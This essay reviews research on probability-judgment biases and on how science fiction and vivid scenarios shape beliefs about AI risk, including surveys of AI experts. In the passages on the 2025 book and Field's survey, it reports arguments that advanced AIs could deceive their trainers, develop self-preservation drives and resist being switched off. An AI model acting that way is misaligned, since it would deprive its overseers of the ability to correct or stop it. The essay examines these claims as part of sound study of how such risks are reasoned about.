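
The students who saw the full tree assigned 46.8% of failures to the starting system, ignition, mischief and "all other problems" combined. When the first three were missing, anyone who noticed the gap should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but students put only 14% there.

The psychologists repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a shortened one. The table's last column gives the share of the missing causes' probability that people moved to "other", calculated from the published averages.

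| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had moved all the missing causes | "Other" on the shortened tree | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

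Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. However, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "other", while the students who saw the same tree moved only 16%. This difference is uncertain because there were so few mechanics, but a later study of fault trees, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still did not adjust fully. Expertise therefore seems to reduce the error without removing it.

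Forgetting the missing causes is only one possible explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered two others. People may trust the diagram to include everything important, or they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and count it under one that is still there. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and looked separately at which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. They concluded that the causes that come to mind are a general source of error in such estimates, and that ambiguous categories add to it.

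Omissions can also lower the estimate for the whole event. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. They also describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. An analyst who gave each system a 1% chance of failing and treated the five as independent would have put the chance of losing all of them at one in ten billion. That calculation would have left out the possibility that a single fire could damage them all.

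### Support theory and totals above 100%

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation for these results. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

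P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support for each. Describing something in more detail generally increases its support. The details may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or draw attention to ones they already knew about. Either way, this produces the unpacking effect, which is the rise in an event's judged probability when the ways it could happen are listed.

Suppose that bad weather, a fuel leak, a computer fault and a stray ship are equally likely to delay a rocket launch. Each cause has a support of 1 when it is named, but any three have a combined support of only 2 when they are described as "something else". Someone judging how likely it is that weather caused a delay will then say 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If four people each judge a different cause this way, their answers add up to 133%. If the description names all the alternatives, their support rises to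 3 and the estimate for weather falls to 25%.

The theory also predicts that the total will be correct when there are only two possibilities. If one person judges the probability of "weather" and another judges "something else", their answers are 33% and 67%. The total exceeds 100% only when people divide the possibilities into more than two parts and judge each part against an unspecified remainder.

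Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, confirmed both predictions. They gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv a description of a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, and the average estimates were as follows:

- 14% that he would die in hospital
- 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year
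- 55% that he would live for between one and ten years
- 69% that he would live for more than ten years

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, yet the estimates add up to 164%. When 149 medical students considered only two possible outcomes for the same patient, their average estimates were 78% for surviving the hospital stay and 21% for dying during it, a total of 99%.

Doctors already know that a patient might live for between one and ten years, so the physicians' estimates were probably too high because the question drew attention to one outcome, not because it told them about a possibility they had missed. Redelmeier and colleagues also compared the answers with published survival figures and found that each of the four groups had overestimated the outcome it judged. This is better evidence of harm than the Istanbul test, which had no correct answer to compare with.

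The physicians probably didn't take the question as a hint that the outcome was fairly likely, because they knew that other doctors were judging different outcomes. A hint should also have raised both estimates when there were only two outcomes, but those estimates correctly added up to 100%. Tversky and Koehler had ruled out hints in another way. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The participants knew that the number was random, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

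Lists of possible diagnoses had a similar effect on less senior doctors. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Some estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". Others saw a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses. Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Those who saw the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although these covered the same possibilities. Their estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% from doctors who saw the short list.

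Such lists can also change decisions. In another study, medical students read about a woman with a fever and headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

The effect also appears in auditing. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) describes an experiment in which experienced staff from large international accounting firms judged how likely various possibilities about a client were. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its judged likelihood.

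These results suggest a problem with adding up estimates of different AI risks. If separate groups of experts judge the chance of a disaster from engineered viruses, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and a loss of control, the total may be too high even if all the experts know the subject well. A single question about "an AI disaster" may produce an estimate that is too low, because people may overlook some of the ways it could happen. The theory predicts that adding separate estimates will give the higher answer, but not which answer will be closer to the truth.

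### Political experts who imagined several futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock examined the effect of scenarios on political experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which draws on about 20 years of their forecasts. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and question their own. According to LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, the foxes consistently forecast better than the hedgehogs, who predicted too much change.

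The foxes succeeded partly because they responded more to new information. When events surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. If the rule required a fall from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%.

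Tetlock also had experts and non-specialists work through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. For Canada, they considered ways the country might hold together and ways Quebec might leave. Imagining these possibilities in detail led people to rate them as more likely, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The foxes' estimates moved more than the hedgehogs' did. The exercise also tended to make forecasts less accurate, because it led people to overestimate the chances of dramatic changes such as the breakup of Canada.

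Foxes may have been more affected because they are willing to accept that an unfamiliar story could be right. Hedgehogs can dismiss any scenario that conflicts with a favourite theory. This makes them less easily swayed by imagined events, but it also makes their forecasts worse when real events contradict the theory. People with good forecasting records could therefore be more vulnerable to scenarios than you would expect from their records, at least when they consider many scenarios without checking that the probabilities are consistent.

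Tetlock's exercises are closer than Carroll's experiment to how people discuss AI, because the experts worked through several possible futures of a complicated system. The exercises combined imagining an outcome with listing ways to reach it, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. They also cover only two cases, Canada and Japan. In a period of rapid change, an exercise that makes change seem more likely could improve forecasts.

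### Frequencies and misread questions

Some psychologists doubt that these answers are errors. Two of the best-known critics are Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, who both worked on the German study of letter frequencies. They argue, in part, that "probable" can mean plausible in ordinary speech, and that people who see "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may assume the first statement means she is not a feminist. If so, choosing the second is reasonable.

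Gigerenzer (1991) also objected to treating judgements about single events as violations of probability theory. Linda is one person, and on one long-standing view, probabilities apply only to events that can be repeated and counted. He argued that the supposed errors largely disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead.

Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer mistakes about combinations when they estimate frequencies. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it a higher percentage. When other students read that the survey covered 100 men and estimated how many belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. This fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many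 of the men were over 55 before they judged the combination. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people could picture a number of individual men more easily, which helped them see that one group was part of the other.

They also tested whether people had misread the questions. When they changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely, compared with 82% for the original wording. Misreading may therefore explain part of the effect, but it seems unlikely to explain the rest. When students chose which statement to bet on for a hypothetical $10, 56% chose the less likely one.

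One experiment used a dice game that did not involve the words "probable" or "and". Students picked one of several color sequences and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can appear only if the shorter one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because its higher proportion of green looked more typical of the die.

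The Istanbul test avoids one of these misreadings. The forecasters who judged only the suspension had not read about an invasion, so they had no reason to take the question to mean "a suspension without an invasion". The other group could have estimated the chance of a suspension if the Soviet Union invaded, which could be as high as the overall chance of a suspension, or higher. But 0.47% seems very low for that estimate, even though the United States had kept diplomatic relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

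Tversky and Kahneman checked for this kind of misreading only among students. When they asked directly what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%. The students who had made the conjunction error gave an average of 45% for the combination of age and heart attack. If those students had been answering the direct question by mistake, the two averages should have been about the same. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the strong link between age and heart attacks raised the students' estimates of the combination but did not replace them.

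Tversky and Kahneman argued that the rules of probability also apply to single events. The chance that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried must equal the chance that he has never married plus the chance that he is divorced or widowed, even though there is only one man. In the same way, a suspension of relations in 1983 could happen with or without an invasion of Poland, so its probability has to include both cases.

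Frequencies also help less when people see only one version of a question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked another group how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. Both questions asked for a count, and every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but the median estimate was 13.4 in the first group and 4.7 in the second. Tversky and Koehler found that totals exceeded 100% both when people judged probabilities and when they judged frequencies, but by less for frequencies.

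Frequencies may therefore have helped in the health survey because they made two related answers easy to compare. Someone who reads a long scenario about AI has no second answer to compare, because the scenario presents its ending together with the steps that lead to it. Readers could create one by estimating the probability of the ending before they start reading. If they then give the whole story a higher probability than they gave its ending alone, at least one estimate must be wrong.

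## Science fiction as evidence about real AI

The best-known stories about AI are fiction. A forecaster may have seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* years before being asked for a probability and still recall the plot easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, that people use such plots as evidence without noticing. He wrote that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people more often than not responded first by mentioning these films or Isaac Asimov's robots.

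Yudkowsky accepted that viewers know a film isn't true. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when people hear about a plan to build a very intelligent machine, they may object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite a war in a distant country. In Yudkowsky's words, the film "is not believed, but it is available". Viewers treat it like a past case and wonder whether the same thing will happen again.

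Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone had argued that brain-computer interfaces would not raise intelligence much, because a character with advanced technology in a Vernor Vinge novel did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional person. He allowed that Vinge's choices as an author might deserve some weight, depending on how far they reflected what Vinge expected to happen.

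A film also influences which possibilities people consider. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* thinks of robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle, and asks who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much the outcome depends on how its designers set it up. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or *A.I.*, which leaves out futures that no film has shown.

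Yudkowsky used information theory to explain why this matters. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. Suppose that a plot has so many specific details that its starting odds are 1 to 2^100. It takes 98 bits of evidence to bring the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and only seven more to bring them to 32 to 1, or about 97%. Nearly all the evidence goes into singling out this plot from the alternatives. A person who begins by asking whether AIs will put humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that stage. (The 100 bits are an illustration, not a measurement.)

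The details of a plot are also a poor sample of what could happen, because writers choose them for drama. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom as pointing out that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. Even a writer with no interest in drama has to choose one path through the future, down to details such as what the hero is carrying, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and admit to having no idea about another.

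### The psychology in the 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, described the fallacy as a mixture of availability and anchoring. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just considered. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration of it, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65.

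Later experiments found that even absurd numbers influence people's estimates. People who first considered whether Albert Einstein had visited the United States by 1215 were as strongly influenced as those who considered a plausible year. Paying people for accuracy or telling them to ignore the number made little or no difference, and most people denied that the number had influenced them. Yudkowsky then asked how much greater an effect to expect from an entire book or television show, but he cited no experiment on fiction that could answer this.

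Watching a film is very different from seeing a number on a wheel of fortune. In the anchoring experiments, participants see a number and then estimate one. *The Terminator* gives a date, which might anchor a forecast of when machines will become dangerous, but it gives no probability that they will. It is also unclear whether a two-hour film should have more influence than a glimpse of a number, since the audience is reminded throughout that the events are made up.

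The chapter's evidence on availability is closer to fiction. Yudkowsky cited a 1979 study by Combs and Slovic, which found that errors in people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with how much two newspapers covered those causes. Newspaper readers, like film audiences, learn about events they have not experienced. But the deaths in newspapers are real, and the correlation could arise because editors and readers are both interested in violent deaths. In the study by Hertwig and colleagues, German participants relied more on deaths among people they knew than on newspaper coverage.

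Yudkowsky also cited experiments to support the claim that details make a story more convincing. Besides the Linda problem and the Istanbul forecasts, he described a study of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. One group was willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while another was willing to pay only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, including that flight.

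His evidence for the claim that films limit which possibilities people consider came mainly from his own conversations. The fault-tree studies, in which people made too little allowance for missing causes, offer some indirect support, although films such as *The Matrix* are not presented as complete lists of possible futures.

### False facts in stories

Psychologists had already begun to test whether people absorb false information from fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing true and false claims about the real world, then take a general-knowledge test. Readers gave both correct and incorrect answers from the stories, and did so more often after repeated readings. They knew they were using the stories, but also became more likely to believe they had known the answers all along.

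Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2023), in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, used the same method with 72 students. In one story, a character hopes to cross the world's largest ocean. Some students read that this was the Pacific, some that it was the Atlantic, and some read no name. The table gives the average results for 24 facts of this kind.

| What the story contained | Students who gave the false answer | Students who gave the correct answer |
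|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 3.5% | 51.4% |
| No answer | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| The false fact | 36.5% | 21.2% |

Students trusted reliable narrators only slightly more than unreliable ones. They repeated 40.6% of the false facts when the narrator seemed responsible and had a good memory, and 32.3% when the narrator was forgetful and undependable.

Marsh and Fazio (2006) found in *Learning errors from fiction* that warning readers about errors in stories did not make them less likely to learn those errors. Marsh and Fazio also gave warned students easier stories, which should have left more attention free for spotting mistakes, but the students were just as suggestible. In a third experiment, summarised by the blog OnFiction (2013), readers who checked every sentence for errors learned fewer of them, but still learned some.

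Knowing a subject may not protect readers from errors in fiction. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that false statements misled people as much about facts they already knew as about facts they did not. People were misled even when they had earlier given the right answer with the highest level of confidence. The study tested general knowledge rather than professional expertise, but if the effect extends to specialists, an AI researcher could absorb a mistake about computers from a novel despite knowing better.

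Science fiction may have less influence than these results suggest. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) put true and false information into realistic and unrealistic stories, and readers used less of the false information from the unrealistic ones. A realistic thriller about an AI company might therefore be harder to keep apart from real life than a film about a robot that travels back in time.

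Readers also have fairly good reason to trust a novelist about oceans, because most novelists get such facts right. In Houghton and colleagues' experiment, a correct fact in the story raised the share of correct answers by 21 percentage points. Viewers have much less reason to think that a screenwriter knows how a superintelligent machine would behave. None of these experiments asked readers how likely the plot was to come true.

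### Films and "killer robots"

In an experiment published in a journal in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films affect opinions about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter also described their experiment on the political science site Good Authority.

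Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and asked which hit films and franchises they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

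Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Opposition was stronger when the question about films came first, but only among the heaviest viewers. In Carpenter's earlier survey, the "killer robots" label had also made no difference to public opposition. Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans dislike the weapons for reasons that have little to do with films.

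A sample of 1,000 is large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. With 500 people in each half, a comparison of two percentages has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points. The result for heavy viewers is less certain because they were a small part of the sample. If, hypothetically, they made up a tenth of it, the gap would have to be about 28 points for the same chance of detection.

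The experiment also tested the effect of being reminded of films, not the effect of having seen them. If the words "autonomous weapons" already make most people think of *The Terminator*, a question about films won't remind them of anything new, and the two halves will give the same answers even if the film influenced everyone. To detect that influence, an experimenter would need people who had never come across the story. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words, but this is weak evidence against an influence, since people in the anchoring experiments didn't notice what had influenced them. Finally, Young and Carpenter measured opposition to a weapon, and someone can strongly oppose a weapon without thinking a robot uprising is likely.

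### What people can picture and what they expect

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They excluded anyone who studied science or engineering or worked in IT. The students first imagined a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen.

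Fifty of the 60 participants mentioned science fiction unprompted. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversation. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Most found it hard to describe a good future in any detail, and those who tried often described little more than smart homes and dishwashing robots.

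The students could vividly picture a machine takeover, but they generally thought it improbable or 100 to 200 years away. They thought the blander future of helpful robots more achievable. This fits Yudkowsky's description of a film as available but not believed better than it fits the idea that people judge an event likely because they can easily imagine it. But only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, so the films may have raised their estimates of milder versions of the same events. The interviews can't measure this effect because there was no group of students who had grown up without the films.

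Personal experience with AI seems to make people rely less on fiction. The students interviewed in 2024–25, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. AI researchers have far more experience of real systems than these students, so fiction might influence them even less, although they may also have read more of it.

### What AI researchers read

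For *What AI researchers read* (2022), Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They found that this reading played a part in the researchers' choice of career and research topics, their communities, how they explained their work, and how they thought about ethics and the future.

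*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of how researchers relate to science fiction. One researcher wanted to work on robots because of Asimov's stories. Another, who worked on networks, said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a "cooler interface" but had not given them their research ideas. A major research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one interviewee took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Some researchers used films such as *The Terminator* in public talks, if only to explain why real AI is different.

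When the researchers discussed the societies their work might lead to, they mentioned Banks's Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and the lives of the Bloomsbury group, a circle of English writers and artists, as a model for a world without work. These examples are more varied, and often more hopeful, than the films the Budapest students remembered. If stories influence researchers' forecasts, they could make some forecasts too optimistic.

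The interviews contain no evidence that this happens. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard did not ask for probabilities or dates, and they called the work a pilot study. With only 20 people, a correlation between reading and forecasts would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and it still would not show whether the reading or the expectation came first.

People's accounts of what inspired them can also be wrong. Dillon warns that many famous examples of fiction leading to an invention are untrue or exaggerated. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a magazine, not in a story. His fictional space elevator did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who spent six months trying unsuccessfully to design one with scientists at an American national laboratory.

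### Fiction as a source of possibilities

Forecasters can also misjudge an event because they can't recall an example of it. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 chapter that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. A novel can supply an example by describing an event its readers had never considered. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that science fiction is useful as "cultural brainstorming", but added that it rewards drama over sensible problem-solving.

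This is compatible with most of Yudkowsky's argument. A forecaster can take a possibility from a novel and then look for evidence elsewhere. The mistakes are to count the novel itself as evidence and to stop looking for other possibilities after the first. Yudkowsky thought the second mistake was more dangerous, because other people's imagined futures discourage readers from imagining their own.

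Some people distrust any forecast that sounds like a film. The forum post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* proposes three questions. Could the prediction be the plot of a successful book or film? Would it mean living in interesting times? Does it promise events within the next three or four decades? The post suggests being a little more sceptical if the answer to all three is yes.

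The post's main example is *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic. Its virus kills 25–30% of the people it infects, often within 48 hours, and society nearly collapses. The post contrasts this with COVID-19, which killed at most about 1% of infected people under 70, usually after at least two weeks. The film did exaggerate, but if someone had predicted in 2011 that a new virus would kill millions of people and close schools around the world within ten years, the answer to all three questions would have been yes, and the reader would have become more doubtful of a correct forecast. The history of pandemics would have been a better guide, since influenza alone had caused four in the previous hundred years.

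Doubting a forecast because it resembles a film is also judging it by resemblance, like guessing that someone is an engineer because they sound like one. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI for this reason, although their interviews did not test this. A few of their students had become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative. Yudkowsky warned more generally in 2008 that people who learn about biases may use that knowledge only against arguments they dislike. The phrase "fictional evidence" is easy to misuse in this way.

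The post's advice still makes some sense, because people repeat exciting forecasts more readily than dull ones. Suppose 20 of 100 dramatic forecasts and 20 of 100 dull ones will come true. People repeat all the dramatic ones but only the dull ones that seem well argued, which are 15 of the 20 that will come true and 20 of the 80 that won't. Of the forecasts that people hear, 43% of the dull ones are right but only 20% of the dramatic ones. That justifies some caution about a dramatic forecast heard second-hand, but someone who has examined the argument for it has better information.

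### The invented stories in a 2025 book

Critics have since accused Yudkowsky of relying on fiction himself. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is a story, and that one of its three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that their own critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

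Barnett and colleagues single out the chapter in which Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI would not want what its makers intended. The chapter contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink. Barnett and colleagues say it contains effectively no empirical research. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to dragons that people have tried to enslave, and suggest that it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can know whether the growth rate would matter, since dragons don't exist. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to arguments about Vinge's character.

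The defence is that the stories only illustrate the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue their main claims in general terms: that training does not give an AI predictable preferences, that its preferences would almost certainly conflict with human ones, and that engineers must solve the problem before the AI is powerful enough to resist them. None of these claims depends on Sable or Mink existing. A reader who commented on the essay added that some arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader argued that if a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is already a reason for concern.

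That defence works for the claim that a catastrophe is possible, because one coherent story is enough to show how it could happen. It is weaker for the title's claim that everyone would die, because a story about one AI cannot show that nearly all AIs would behave the same way. The title's claim therefore has to depend on the general argument.

Much of the dispute is about that argument and doesn't depend on the Sable story. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only an animal's genes, while AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network, which should make the result easier to predict. They also argue that companies can find and fix problems in successive models, as they have with cars and planes.

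A story can affect how readers judge an argument even when the argument doesn't need it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that in forecasting "every added detail is an extra burden", and the story of Sable has many details. Its exact events are very unlikely to happen, even if he and Soares are right about the danger, but a reader who finds them convincing may then find the general claim more convincing too. Comparing readers of the whole book with readers of a version without the stories would test this. A Harvard event about the book offers less direct evidence.

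## Tests of whether vivid texts and talks change beliefs about AI risk

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each one of four short texts, including a vivid scenario about the near future. "P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth of them answered. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

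The four texts were:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, on the danger of AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones
- an excerpt from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about technology, which is mainly about technologies other than AI
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional scenario
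- a WIRED news article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention human extinction and served as a baseline

Before and after reading, the experts rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. It was small for every text, and the experts responded to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the news article.

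The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". In an earlier pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductions to AI safety and showed similar tastes. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers and often complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear. The pilot study did not measure changes of belief, though, and a reader who dislikes a story can still find its ending easier to imagine afterwards.

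Field's experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. A comparison of two groups of 22 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations, which is about one point on the five-point scale for the statement about overstated risks. Comparing changes in ratings instead of final ratings makes the test more sensitive. Assuming each person's two ratings correlate at 0.8, the detectable difference falls to about 0.65 points. The difference would be that large if, for example, 65% of Aschenbrenner's readers moved one step towards concern and none of the WIRED readers moved.

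Short texts rarely have such a large effect. Field would have needed about 300 people per text to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations with the same reliability. With 22 per text, the chance of detecting it was about one in nine. Combining all 87 readers gives a better test of whether reading any of the texts changed their views. On the same assumption, this test could detect an average change of about 0.23 points, so the four texts together probably didn't cause a large shift.

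Field suggested that the experts barely changed their views because those views were firm and coherent. That may be true, but the same result would be likely if one text had a modest effect that the experiment failed to detect.

The nine statements also measured agreement rather than probability. Before the reading, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone could hold both views while putting the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and could raise that to 4% without changing any of the nine ratings.

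### Tools and agents

Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

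The first group also knew less about AI safety research. For example, 41% of experts unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well or fairly well. Field thought some skepticism might come from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read it.

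These clusters could be schemas, which fill gaps in memory and expectation, or they could be sets of opinions that fit together. Someone who thinks an AI will have no goals of its own can reason that it won't resist being turned off, and then worry less about a catastrophe, without any stored picture of how AI behaves.

Part of the pattern comes from the mix of professions. Safety researchers gave the statement about overstated risks an average of 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics, and the two groups also differed sharply on whether we can always turn AIs off. Combining groups with such different averages would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two statements, even if responses to them were unrelated within each group. Field counted only correlations of at least 0.25, so the mix of professions does not explain the whole cluster.

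Answers about AI can also correlate when the beliefs have little logical connection. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey by the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues, ranging from plagiarism to autonomous weapons. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. Either a general unease about AI or a habit of choosing high numbers on any scale could produce this result.

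Field's survey does not show whether the experts have schemas, because it did not test memory and consistent opinions alone could explain the correlations. A researcher could test this by having the experts read an ambiguous report about an AI model that went outside the limits of a test, then asking them a week later to pick out sentences that had appeared in it. If the agent and tool views work as schemas, people with the agent view should wrongly recognise a sentence about the model hiding its actions, and people with the tool view should wrongly recognise one about an engineer's mistake. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage them from guessing based on their opinions.

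### The Harvard event

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people for probabilities. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book criticized the year before for its use of stories. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

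Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They were asked to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

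The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
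| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

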